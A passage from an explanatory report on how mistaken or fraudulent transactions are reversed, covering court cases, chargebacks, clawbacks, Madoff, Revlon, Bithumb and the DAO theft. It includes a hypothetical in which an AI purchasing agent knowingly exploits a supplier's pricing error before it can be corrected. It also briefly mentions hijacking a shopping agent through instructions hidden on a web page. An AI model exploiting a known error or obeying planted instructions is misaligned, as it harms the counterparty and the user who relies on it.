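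Neither court based its decision on whether the side whose trades were cancelled had already acted on them. Elliott complained of losing profit it had expected to make, and the court thought it should have seen the risk of cancellation in such a market. B2C2's software, however, had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Quoine could not undo those sales, so its reversal left B2C2 in the position of a share dealer who has resold stock from a cancelled purchase. Yet Quoine's opponents did not give this as a reason for the trades to stand, and even Mance treated it as a matter for damages.

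Elliott received nothing. B2C2 won, but the trial judge refused to order Quoine to hand back the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that returning it would have caused Quoine serious hardship. The judge left damages for a later hearing. A wrongly cancelled trade can become impossible to restore exactly, leaving compensation as the only remedy.

### If the trader is an AI agent

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". An AI agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same request, and nobody writes out its responses in advance.

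Suppose a company tells its agent to buy 500 office chairs as cheaply as possible. A supplier's website lists $250 chairs at $2.50 because of a fault, and the agent orders them. The firm that developed the model knows nothing about chairs, and the company's manager doesn't see the price until the order has gone through. A court looking for a programmer who foresaw the mistake would probably find none, and the supplier would have to deliver. Under Mance's test, the supplier would not have to deliver, because any reasonable buyer would see that the price was wrong.

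The agent's log could complicate the majority's approach. If the manager read about the price before the purchase and let it continue, the manager's knowledge would count. But the log might instead contain a note by the agent that the price was probably an error and that it had decided to order before the supplier corrected it. B2C2's software could not have written such a note, and the Singapore judges did not have to decide whether one would count as the buyer's knowledge.

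## Card chargebacks and payments that cannot be recalled

A shopper who pays by credit card can often get the money back months later, because card networks such as Visa and Mastercard can make the merchant's bank return it after the cardholder disputes the payment. This forced return is called a chargeback. Someone who wires the same sum to a fraudster may have only hours to get it back, even though banks keep good records of both kinds of payment.

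Two banks take part. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card, and the acquirer is the bank that collects card payments for the merchant.

### A disputed coat

Suppose Dana orders a $400 coat online, pays by credit card and never receives it. In the US, the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 lets her dispute the charge. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the procedure in Regulation Z. Under its *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, her written complaint must reach the card issuer within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the charge. She doesn't have to contact the shop first. Late delivery, the wrong goods and unauthorized charges also count as billing errors. Poor quality doesn't count if the buyer has accepted the goods.

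The act requires the issuer to acknowledge Dana's complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two complete billing cycles, and no later than 90 days (OpenJurist, *15 USC 1666*). In the meantime, she can withhold the $400, and the issuer can't try to collect it or report her as late. The issuer may give her a temporary credit.

To recover the money from the shop, the issuer files a dispute under one of the network's reason codes, which describe what went wrong. Visa's code for goods that never arrived is 13.1. The acquirer has to give up the $400, which it then takes from the shop, usually charging a fee as well. If the shop has gone bankrupt, the acquirer bears the loss.

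The code also determines how the dispute proceeds. In fraud cases, Visa's rules assign the loss automatically, according to the *Visa Chargeback Guide* from ChargebackStop, a firm that helps merchants fight disputes. An online shop that skipped 3D Secure, an extra identity check, normally has to pay. In a case like Dana's, the banks exchange evidence instead, and the shop might send a delivery receipt with her signature.

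If the issuer accepts the evidence, the shop gets its $400 back and Dana owes it again. If not, the banks make a last attempt to agree, called pre-arbitration. If that fails, either bank can ask the network to decide. The merchants' time limits in this table come from Chargeflow and from Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Process*. Both firms sell dispute services.

| Stage | Time limit | Who is short of the $400 |
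|---|---|---|
| Dana complains | 60 days from the statement | The issuer |
| The issuer files a chargeback | Usually 120 days at Visa | The shop |
| The shop sends evidence | 30 days at Visa, 45 at Mastercard | The shop, until the issuer accepts it |
| The network arbitrates | 10 days to file at Visa | The losing side |

The legal and network timetables can conflict. Once the legal period for resolving the complaint has passed, the issuer can't take back a credit it gave Dana for the missing coat, even if new evidence shows that she received the coat. If the shop wins the dispute after that date, the issuer loses the $400.

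Network rules can also give customers much longer to dispute a payment than the law does. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, which announced changes for 2021, describes a limit for goods that never arrived because the merchant failed. The issuer could dispute the payment until 120 days after the last date the customer expected delivery, but no later than 540 days after the payment. Someone who booked a holiday a year ahead could still recover the money if the travel company collapsed before departure.

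### Debit payments

A debit card takes money straight from the customer's account, so a right to withhold payment would be useless. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, requires the bank to return the money provisionally if it can't finish its investigation quickly. According to Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, the bank normally has 10 business days to investigate, but can take 45 calendar days, or 90 for debit card purchases in shops, if it gives the customer a provisional credit. It may hold back up to $50 of the credit if it has reason to believe that the payment was unauthorised.

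The customer again has 60 days from the statement, but can complain by phone. The bank must prove that a disputed payment was authorised. If it can't, it must correct the error, subject to limits on the customer's share of the loss. The CFPB says in its official commentary that even after the 60 days, the bank must apply those limits before it charges the customer for an unauthorised transfer.

These procedures protect consumers, so a company whose agent pays suppliers with a business card has to rely mainly on network rules and its contract with the bank. The difference in protection is larger for automated debits from bank accounts. Nacha governs the US system for these debits, and its rules give a consumer's bank 60 days to return an unauthorised debit but generally give a company's bank two banking days.

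### False disputes

Dana might have received the coat and lied. If the shop paid $240 for it and the dispute fee is perhaps $20, a successful false dispute costs the shop about $260, plus the $160 profit it expected. Recovering the $260 would take the profit from nearly two more coats. A small shop may decide that a $400 dispute isn't worth the staff time, which makes lying easier.

Nobody has a reliable count of such cases. A fraud code can cover a stolen card, a customer who is lying, or one who has forgotten the purchase or doesn't recognise the shop's name on the statement. Many published estimates come from firms that sell merchants protection against disputes and benefit from alarming numbers. Apgar (2026), in *Chargebacks*, used merchants' reports of their internal and external costs per dispute, but Mastercard, which sells dispute services, sponsored the work. Merchants also have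 reason to blame customers for disputes that the merchants caused through late deliveries or confusing subscriptions.

Chargebacks cost merchants money but also help them, because customers are more willing to buy from an unfamiliar shop if they know they can dispute the payment.

### Chasing a wire transfer

A wire transfer has no equivalent of the chargeback. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment, the sender's bank can generally only ask for it back. Citibank, for example, had to go to court after it mistakenly wired almost $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon in 2020. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises fraud victims to immediately ask their bank for a recall and a letter of indemnity, in which the sender's bank promises to cover the recipient's bank's losses if returning the money turns out to be wrong.

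The FBI can also ask the recipient's bank to freeze the account. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), its recovery team tried this in 3,900 cases in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. The rate was 61% for transfers within the US and, by subtraction, about 52% for those sent abroad.

These rates overstate how much money victims get back. The team pursues only cases that meet its criteria, which leaves out many victims who report too late. The FBI's domestic "recovery rate" also measures money frozen, not money returned. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Scam Loss Recoveries in the First Half of 2025* (2025), Singapore police froze or recovered S$56.7 million in that period. Victims lost S$456 million over the same six months, about eight times as much.

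Thieves try to move the money before anyone can freeze it. The FBI describes account takeovers with 50 or more simultaneous payments to accounts at several banks. Its team now also pursues "second hop" transfers, in which the first recipient has already passed the money on.

Instant payments give banks even less time. The two US systems, RTP and FedNow, complete a payment in seconds, and the sender can't cancel it. Regulation E protects consumers if a thief sends the payment from their account. If the thief persuades them to send it themselves, the bank usually owes them nothing under the regulation, because they authorised the payment.

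### Britain's refunds for tricked customers

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending a bank transfer. The Payment Systems Regulator set this rule for Faster Payments, the main instant payment system, and the Bank of England did the same for large same-day transfers. The victim's bank normally has five business days to pay. It can deduct up to £100 and need not refund more than £85,000 per claim. The recipient's bank then pays half the cost, which gives it a reason to look for accounts that thieves use to receive money.

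Suppose a fraudster persuades a man to transfer £10,000 and withdraws it the same afternoon. The man's bank refunds him £9,900 and collects £4,950 of that from the fraudster's bank. The victim has lost £100 and each bank £4,950, while the fraudster still has the £10,000. The banks have compensated the victim for most of his loss without reversing the theft.

The PSR (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the losses in eligible claims. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, found a smaller improvement across all confirmed transfer scams, from 54% of losses refunded before the policy to 65% after it. Those scams include payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and other transfers that the requirement doesn't cover.

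Critics of refunds worry that customers will become careless, much as critics of cancelled stock trades worry that brokers will. The PSR has seen no sign of this, and firms rejected only 3% of claims for customer carelessness. But a survey cited by Frontier Economics found that only 24% of consumers had heard of the policy. The rest could hardly have become careless because of it, so the effect might still appear as awareness grows.

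Frontier Economics estimates that scams over Faster Payments fell by £73 million a year, with the largest falls at firms that had the worst records. Their extra prevention and administration costs were between £44 million and £56 million. The trade association UK Finance counted a 19% rise in transfer fraud in 2025, but it dates each scam by when the bank closed the claim, so its figure includes older investment scams that victims discovered late.

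The bigger doubt is whether fraudsters moved to payments the rules don't cover. Scams involving international transfers rose by £39 million a year. Frontier Economics estimates that if the policy caused all of that rise, its net effect was between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, after allowing for scams that victims have yet to report. The policy clearly helps victims, but the evidence that it reduces fraud overall is weak. The PSR planned to consult on changes in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

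The main ways to pay compare as follows:

| Payment | Time to act | Chance of getting the money back |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer credit card | 60 days from the statement, often longer under network rules | Good for non-delivery or a stolen card |
| US consumer debit | 60 days from the statement | Good unless the bank proves authorisation |
| Wire transfer | No guaranteed window | 58% frozen in the FBI's 2025 cases |
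| US instant payment | Seconds | Poor if the customer sent it |
| UK bank transfer to a fraudster | 13 months | 88% of eligible losses refunded |
| Cryptocurrency | Usually none after confirmation | Depends mostly on the recipient |

### Purchases by AI agents

Most of these protections depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. Suppose Dana gives a shopping agent her credit card details and tells it to buy running shoes for under $100. It buys a $95 pair she finds hideous. She authorised the purchase and the shop delivered what the agent ordered, so she has no obvious billing error to report. She can return the shoes if the shop's policy allows it.

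If the agent buys a $900 pair instead, it has exceeded Dana's instructions, but she may still have to pay. Regulation Z covers charges made by a person without "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority arises when a cardholder's conduct reasonably leads others to believe that someone may act for her. Dana gave the agent her card, and the shop knew nothing about the $100 limit. A court might also decide that software isn't a "person" and that Dana made the purchase herself, using the agent as a tool. The CFPB leaves questions of authority to state or other law.

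Regulation E is harsher on consumers. Its official commentary holds them liable when someone they have given access to their account exceeds their instructions, until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The CFPB had people in mind, such as a relative who borrows a debit card. If the same principle applies to AI agents, a customer who spots an unwanted payment in the agent's log can call the bank to block further payments, but can't have that one reversed.

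A fraudster could also take over Dana's agent through instructions hidden on a web page. This is closer to card theft, because she never chose to let the fraudster spend her money. But a shop that receives a normal-looking order from her agent can't easily tell whether the agent has been taken over.

Payment companies have begun to record what the customer agreed to:

- **Google's** Agent Payments Protocol (2025) uses digitally signed statements called mandates. One type records a customer's instructions in advance, such as a price limit, and another records approval of an exact basket and price.
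- **OpenAI** and the payments firm Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025. It gives the merchant a payment token with a maximum amount and an expiry date in place of the customer's card number.
- **Visa's** Intelligent Commerce (2025) lets customers set spending limits and conditions, and its Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants to recognise approved agents.
- **Mastercard's** Agent Pay (2025) links payment tokens to registered agents. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and announced in 2026, adds a tamper-resistant record of the customer's instructions.

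If the payment system enforced the limit, it would block the $900 shoes before there was anything to dispute. A shop that could see the limit would also struggle to argue that the agent appeared to have authority to exceed it. The $95 shoes would still go through, and the signed record would help the shop show that Dana had agreed to such a purchase. If she had approved the exact basket without looking closely, her case would be even weaker.

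Britain's refund requirement may not cover agents' mistakes either. It applies when somebody has "manipulated, deceived or persuaded" a consumer into authorising a payment. If an agent types the wrong account number, there is no fraud. If it pays a fake invoice while its owner is asleep, the fraudster has deceived the software, and the owner's bank could argue that no consumer was deceived.

### The $250,000 tip

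On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip in cryptocurrency to a stranger on X who had asked for money for his uncle's tetanus treatment. Instead, it sent its entire holding of a token that strangers had named after it. In a post reproduced by ForkLog, the agent put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars.

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent and given it a wallet containing $50,000. The token's creators had separately given the agent 5% of the supply. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* recounts Pash's explanation of the mistake. The agent's session had crashed, and after a restart it still had its saved files but had lost the information that it owned the large allocation. It bought a small number of tokens for the tip, checked its balance of 52 million, and treated them all as tokens it had just bought. It then sent the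 entire balance.

The blockchain recorded the transfer and the recipient's address, but no issuer could claim the tokens back. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes. He received only around $40,000 for tokens worth $441,000 at the market price, probably because there were so few buyers. The price later rose, and the tokens would have been worth almost $550,000.

Even a cooperative recipient would have had trouble undoing the mistake, because the $40,000 wouldn't have bought back 53 million tokens at the later price. Trading fees and new interest in the token raised the value of the agent's wallet above $300,000, so the publicity from the mistake may have made up for much of the loss. A cap on the size of each transfer would have been a more dependable remedy.

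Customers who let agents trade through ordinary financial firms may also have to bear the losses. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reviewed the terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. It also reported that regulators and Congress had begun asking about agents that misread instructions and trade before anyone can stop them. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, but under the company's terms the customer bears the loss even if the two don't match.

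## Clawbacks of pay, fraud proceeds and mistaken transfers

A clawback is the use of a statute, contract or court order to recover money already paid out. Unlike a chargeback, it usually means pursuing the recipient, sometimes years later, who may have spent the money or have a good legal argument for keeping it. Lawyers also use the word for the return of confidential documents sent to an opponent by mistake, which raises different problems.

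### Executive pay

A company may pay its chief executive a bonus for record profits, then find an accounting error and publish corrected accounts, called a restatement. Two American laws can require the executive to give money back.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 304 applies when misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay all the bonuses and share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the false figures, plus any profit from selling its shares in that time. They must repay even if someone else committed the misconduct. In 2011, Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC never accused him of taking part in the fraud. Only the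 SEC, not shareholders, can sue under section 304.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 called for a broader clawback, which the SEC adopted in October 2022 as Rule 10D-1. Stock exchanges enforce the rule by refusing to list companies that don't comply (PwC, *Exchange Act Rule 10D-1*). It affects more than 5,300 companies, according to BakerHostetler's *SEC Adopts Final Rule Requiring Recovery of Incentive-Based Compensation Awarded in Error*. The exchanges' standards took effect on 2 October 2023 (Grant Thornton, *Clawback of executive compensation*).

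Under Rule 10D-1, a company that restates its accounts must recover excess incentive pay from all its current and former executive officers, even if nobody did anything wrong. The rule covers the three completed financial years before the company had to prepare the restatement, and the excess is any incentive pay above what the officers would have received under the corrected figures.

Suppose a chief executive earns a $1 million bonus if profit reaches $100 million, plus $50,000 for each further $1 million. In March 2026, the company finds that it has overstated its profit in two of the last three years:

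| Year | Reported profit | Bonus paid | Corrected profit | Bonus earned | To be returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $110m | $1.5m | $104m | $1.2m | $0.3m |
| 2024 | $108m | $1.4m | $99m | $0 | $1.4m |
| 2025 | $112m | $1.6m | $112m | $1.6m | $0 |
| Total | | $4.5m | | $2.8m | $1.7m |

The 2024 error is only 1.5 times the size of the 2023 error, but it costs the executive almost five times as much because the corrected profit falls below the target. An error in the 2022 accounts would cost the executive nothing, since that year is outside the look-back period. The executive must return the full $1.7 million, including any part paid in tax, and the company can't reimburse the loss or pay for insurance against it.

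This applies even to an executive who had nothing to do with the accounts, which can seem harsh. Cooley's *SEC adopts clawback rules* (2022) quotes the SEC's explanation that the law exists to recover pay the company awarded in error, "regardless of whether the executive officer directly contributed to the error". The executive in the example loses only money that the bonus plan would not have paid on the true figures. Section 304 is closer to a penalty because it takes the whole bonus.

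The SEC's clawback rules also cover smaller restatements, known as "little r", in which a company corrects an error that didn't seriously distort its earlier accounts but would distort the current ones if left uncorrected or corrected all at once. Leaving them out would have given managers a reason to classify errors as small, according to an SEC staff memo described in Mondaq's *SEC adopts final rules on compensation clawbacks*.

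Companies disclose recoveries individually in their annual filings, and there is no official running total for the years since 2023. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) is part of a series that reviews restatements and clawbacks each quarter. A restatement often leads to no recovery, because the corrected figure wasn't used in the bonus formula or the executives had missed their targets anyway. Collecting money owed by an executive who still works for the company is fairly easy, since the company can deduct it from future pay or cancel shares it hasn't yet handed over.

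The SEC is considering changes to its executive pay rules and held a roundtable on them in June 2025. Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026) lists clawbacks among the areas the SEC may reconsider. A 2026 proposal would cut pay disclosure for most public companies, but Morrison & Foerster stressed that it would have no effect until the SEC adopted a final rule. In August 2026, the SEC sent a proposal on executive pay disclosure to the White House for review, according to Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026). The SEC could narrow Rule 10D-1, but only Congress can remove the requirement to have such a rule.

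### Madoff's fictitious profits

Bernard Madoff's investment firm collapsed in December 2008. It had sent customers statements showing steady profits, but had bought no securities for them and paid withdrawals out of other customers' deposits. A court-appointed trustee, Irving Picard, has been recovering the money since.

Picard ignored the invented profits and counted only the cash each customer had put in and taken out. Suppose Ruth and Omar each deposited $1 million. Ruth withdrew $1.6 million before the collapse, while Omar withdrew nothing and received a final statement showing $3 million. Omar's claim is for $1 million. Ruth has no claim, and $600,000 of what she withdrew was other people's money. Some customers argued that Picard should honour their statements, but an appeal court rejected this in 2011 because honouring them would have rewarded customers who had already withdrawn false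 profits at the expense of those who hadn't.

The method depended on the records of a firm that had falsified its trades. Several hundred accounts contained entries marked "PW", for "profit withdrawal", and one customer, Aaron Blecker, denied receiving the money. After a trial in 2018, the court accepted the entries as evidence of real payments. *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report* (Picard, 2026) states that Blecker had no credible evidence against them and had accepted the matching reductions to his accounts for 23 years.

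Bankruptcy law lets a trustee undo some payments a firm made before it failed. The look-back period is usually 90 days for payments that favoured one creditor over others and two years for payments made to further a fraud. New York law can extend the two-year period to six. Settlements listed by the Madoff Trustee (2026) reflect all three periods. The investment company Trotanoy, for example, returned everything it had withdrawn in the 90 days before Madoff's firm failed, almost $29 million. But in 2014 an appeal court ruled that a legal protection for securities payments limited the trustee, Picard, to the two-year period in most of his cases against customers. If Ruth had made her last withdrawal in 2005, she could probably have kept the $600,000.

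If Ruth withdrew the whole $1.6 million in the last two years, the amount she must return depends on whether she acted in good faith. A recipient who gave value in good faith can keep an amount equal to what she gave. Ruth's $1 million deposit counts as value, but Madoff's invented profits don't, so she must return $600,000 even if she suspected nothing. If she did not act in good faith, she must return all $1.6 million. She can then claim for her lost deposit alongside Omar.

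Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in 2014 that recipients lacked good faith only if they knew about the fraud or deliberately avoided learning of it, and that Picard had to set out the evidence of this at the start of each case. An appeal court overturned both rulings in 2021. It held that recipients had to prove their own good faith, and that they could lose the defence if they had known of warning signs that should have led them to investigate. This made it easier to pursue banks and professional investors, who were better able to check Madoff's claims than a retired customer was.

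Much of the money had also passed to others. "Feeder funds" collected money from investors, placed it with Madoff and later passed his payments back to them. Picard can pursue these later recipients too, but they have a similar good-faith defence. At the end of March 2026 he still had 50 such cases open. A month later, according to *Judge Holds Off Hearing On Madoff Cash Tracing Methods* (Archer, 2026), the judge said it was too early for a hearing on how to trace billions of dollars through more than two dozen parties.

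Winning in court may not end the effort to recover money. Picard won a judgment of $16.88 million against two Sage family businesses and their partners in April 2022. A year later he filed three more lawsuits to recover money that the businesses had passed on, and one was still pending in April 2026. He has also dropped claims against some former customers who showed that repayment would cause them hardship.

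By 21 August 2026, Picard had recovered or reached agreements to recover about $15.485 billion. He succeeded in large part because those he pursued were wealthy. The largest recovery, $5 billion, came from the estate of Jeffry Picower, a wealthy investor. If a fraud's proceeds had gone to thousands of people who spent them, its victims could expect to recover much less.

The costs had reached $2.81 billion by March 2026, or about 18 cents for every dollar recovered. Fees for Picard's law firm, Baker & Hostetler, made up $1.83 billion of that. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which brokerage firms fund, pays these costs, so none of the money comes from the victims. SIPC also advances up to $500,000 to each customer with a valid claim.

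By then, customers had received 72.8% of their claims on top of these advances, with the total capped at the full claim. Omar would have all of his $1 million back, while someone with a $10 million claim would have about $7.8 million. Neither would get anything for inflation or lost interest over more than 17 years, because an appeal court ruled this out in 2015.

People who invested through feeder funds weren't Madoff's direct customers and couldn't claim from Picard. A separate Justice Department fund paid $4.3 billion to 40,930 victims, according to Sherwood News' *41,000 Bernie Madoff victims have now got 94% of their losses back*.

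### Citibank and Revlon

In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a loan to Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $8 million in interest, but it also sent them almost $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan, as Torys' *Revlon erroneous payment decision reversed on appeal* (2022) explains. To pay only the interest, staff had to enter a repayment of the entire loan and tick three boxes to divert the principal to an internal account. They ticked only one of the boxes, and three people approved the payment.

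Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but a group of investment managers kept more than $500 million, according to Choate (2022).

Someone who receives money by mistake normally has to return it. New York law makes an exception called discharge for value. A creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a debt can keep it if the creditor did nothing to cause the mistake and had no notice of it. The rule lets businesses treat a payment as final without investigating where it came from.

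In February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the managers could keep the money. Loeb & Loeb's *Second Circuit Reverses Ruling* (2022) lists his reasons: Revlon owed the lenders money, the payments matched the debt exactly, nobody had tricked Citibank, and the lenders had no notice of the mistake. The exact match was strong evidence for the managers. According to Lincoln Daily News, they also argued that a sophisticated bank was unlikely to make such a mistake and that Revlon's owner, Ronald Perelman, had rescued the company before.

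An appeal court reversed the decision in September 2022, for two reasons. One was that the lenders had ignored warning signs. Revlon was in financial trouble, and its debt was trading so far below face value that it could have bought the loan back for much less than it owed. It had also recently taken steps to avoid having to repay the loan early. McGuireWoods' *I Can't Get No Satisfaction* notes that this would have made no sense if Revlon was about to repay early anyway. The court held that a prudent investor would have made inquiries, and a call to Citibank would have revealed the mistake.

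The other reason was that the loan wasn't due for another three years. Judge Pierre Leval read the exception as covering only money that a creditor already has the right to receive.

Furman and the appeal judges disagreed about how suspicious a creditor has to be and which debts the exception covers. Leval's second reason is simpler and would have been enough to decide the case even if the lenders had suspected nothing. His first reason resembles the 2021 ruling on Madoff's investors, since both courts expected professionals to follow up warning signs.

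The lenders had not spent money in reliance on the payment in a way that would have made returning it unfair, but they had a lot to lose because Revlon had filed for bankruptcy in June 2022. If they kept Citibank's money, Citibank would bear most of the loss on Revlon's loan. If they returned it, they would again be creditors of a bankrupt company. Citibank got the money back later that year. The managers were solvent, and a court order had stopped them from distributing the disputed money during the case.

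### Bithumb's 620,000 bitcoin

On 6 February 2026, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb made a mistake almost fifty times as large and reversed nearly all of it the same day. It had meant to share 620,000 won (about $400) in prizes among 249 customers, but an employee entered the unit as bitcoin. Bithumb credited the customers with 620,000 bitcoin, worth about $44 billion.

Bithumb mistakenly credited users with 620,000 bitcoin, far more than it had. The previous autumn it had held 175 of its own and 42,619 for customers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. Trades on Bithumb only change balances in the exchange's own database and don't move coins on the blockchain. The mistaken credits existed only in that database, so Bithumb could delete them without asking anyone. It blocked trading and withdrawals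 on the affected accounts within 35 minutes and recovered 99.7% of the bitcoin, according to Reuters' *South Korean crypto firm accidentally sends $44 billion in bitcoins to users* (2026).

By then, 86 customers had sold 1,788 bitcoin. Bithumb covered these coins with its own assets, so the buyers could keep what they had bought. Most of the sellers' proceeds were still in their Bithumb accounts as won or other cryptocurrencies. Financial News' *Bithumb mobilizes to recover mistakenly paid Bitcoin* (2026) reported that by 4:30 the next morning Bithumb had still not recovered the value of 125 bitcoin, about 13 billion won. Customers had moved around 3 billion won of that to their bank accounts and apparently spent the rest on other cryptocurrencies.

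Bithumb then contacted the sellers one by one. In March it sued the four who still refused to pay, seeking a total of about 644 million won (roughly $400,000). 홍 (2026) explains in *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목* that Korea's Civil Act requires anyone who gains at another's expense without legal cause to return the gain. The customers had little chance of showing good faith, because Bithumb had advertised prizes of no more than 50,000 won. Bithumb has won three of the cases, and those judgments are final. 박 (2026) reports in *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고* that the court will rule on the largest case, for about 430 million won, on 19 January 2027.

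Civil recovery doesn't depend on a criminal conviction. In 2021, South Korea's Supreme Court sided with a man who had received bitcoin worth about 1.4 billion won by mistake and moved it to another of his accounts. The court reasoned that criminal law didn't protect cryptocurrency in the same way as ordinary money. Lawyers disagreed about whether Bithumb's customers had committed a crime, but the customers could owe the money either way.

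Deleting the credits didn't help customers who had sold their own bitcoin when the sudden selling pushed down the price on Bithumb. The exchange promised them the difference plus 10%. It paid users about 2.5 billion won after the error, according to *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026). That is almost four times what it was seeking in the four lawsuits.

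### When the recipient can keep the money

Bithumb acted quickly because the money was still on its own ledger. Once money has left, even a court order recovers little if the recipient is bankrupt. A recipient who acted in good faith can also defeat a claim, even if they still have all the money.

Suppose a property manager in New York uses an AI agent to pay its clients' bills. One client, Anna, owes a roofer $50,000. The agent pays the roofer but takes the money from another client, Paul. If the manager holds both clients' money in one account and has only charged the payment to the wrong client, it can quickly correct its books. If the money came from Paul's own bank account, someone has to repay him.

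If Anna's bill was already due and the roofer had no reason to suspect a mistake, the roofer can probably keep the $50,000. Paul would have to recover it from Anna, whose debt he has paid, or from the manager. If Anna is bankrupt, he might get only a few cents on the dollar from her, and the manager would probably have to cover the rest. If her bill wasn't due for another three months, Paul could recover the money from the roofer under the appeal court's reasoning in the Revlon case, provided the roofer could still pay.

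The log would show whose money the agent had used, but the roofer's right to keep the payment depends partly on what the roofer knew. Emails in which the roofer complained that Anna was broke could therefore help Paul more than anything in the log.

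## The 2016 Ethereum fork after the DAO theft

In July 2016, users of the Ethereum blockchain recovered coins worth tens of millions of dollars from an attacker they could not identify, whereas Picard, Citibank and Bithumb had all known whom to sue. The users changed the software that keeps everyone's balances. They had time to do this because the coins were stuck in an account that the attacker could not yet empty.

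### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, with no bank in charge. An owner makes a payment by signing a transaction with a private key, which works like a secret password. In 2016, Ethereum's miners gathered transactions into blocks and raced to solve computing puzzles. The winner added the next block to the chain and earned new coins. Cryptographic fingerprints link the blocks, as in a tamper-resistant action log. In 2022, validators replaced the miners. They lock up coins as a deposit, and those who lock up more add more blocks.

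Every computer on the network checks new blocks against the rules in its own software and ignores any that break them. A person or group can therefore edit the ledger only if enough other users install software that accepts the edit. A hard fork changes the rules in a way that makes old software reject the new blocks, so the chain splits in two if some users don't adopt the change. A soft fork only tightens the rules, so old software still accepts the new blocks.

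A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that can hold coins and pay them out by its own rules. Users run it by sending it a transaction, and they pay the miner a fee, called gas, for the computation.

### The flaw in The DAO

The German firm Slock.it created The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", a smart contract that acted as an investment fund without managers. In a four-week sale in spring 2016, about 11,000 people bought its tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and expected to vote on which projects to fund. By 26 May it held 11.5 million ether, or 16% of all ether in existence, worth $150 million, according to *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on “The DAO”* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016). The paper called for a pause because the fund's rules gave investors reasons to vote against their real opinions.

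An investor who disagreed with the others could leave only by "splitting", which meant proposing a new fund, called a child DAO, waiting at least seven days and then moving their share into it. The code, which WithSecure (2016) reproduced, carried out the split in a dangerous order. It sent the share to the child DAO, then paid the investor any reward due, and only then set the investor's balance to zero.

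If the investor was a smart contract, the reward payment ran that contract's code. The attacker's code called the split function again at that moment. Suppose the attacker's tokens entitled it to 100 ether. The first call would move 100 ether, the balance would still show 100, and the second call would move another 100. Thirty calls would move 3,000 ether. *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again* (Sirer, 2026) compares this to a cash machine that hands over the notes before deducting them from the account. Gray's cash machine, described 35 years before the theft, updated the account before handing over the notes.

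Programmers already knew about this type of flaw, which a blog post had explained on 9 June. WithSecure worked out from the seven-day rule that the attacker had acted by 10 June. Developers proposed a fix on 14 June but did not implement it in time, according to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* (2024).

On 17 June, the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth $50 million to $60 million, into a child DAO. Fortune (2016) quoted an open letter, supposedly from the attacker, that gave the figure as 3,641,694 ether and called it a reward for using a feature of the code.

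### The waiting period

The child DAO ran the same code as its parent, so the attacker could not withdraw the ether immediately either. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's creator, told users that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker could not withdraw anything for about 27 days. Turning the child DAO's holdings back into ordinary ether would then take another 34 days, according to *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), a post on Hacking Distributed, a blog by Sirer and other researchers. The two periods together lasted until about 17 August. *The DAO Fork* (Osterrieder, 2025) gives a single deadline of 28 days, after which the attacker would have owned the ether for good, but when the first period ended, the attacker could only begin the second.

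The delay was designed to give a new fund time to sell its tokens, not to stop thieves. Sirer had criticised The DAO's waiting periods because they trapped honest investors. If the ether had gone to an ordinary account instead, the attacker could have sent it to an exchange within minutes.

Friendly hackers used the time to rescue the remaining ether, originally worth about $100 million, by exploiting the same flaw to move it into a child DAO of their own. They joined an existing split proposal because a new one would have taken seven days (Junion 2021, *The DAO hack*). But investors who fled into child DAOs were still using the flawed code, and the attacker had already joined some of their splits and could try to drain them again.

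### A ban that miners could not afford

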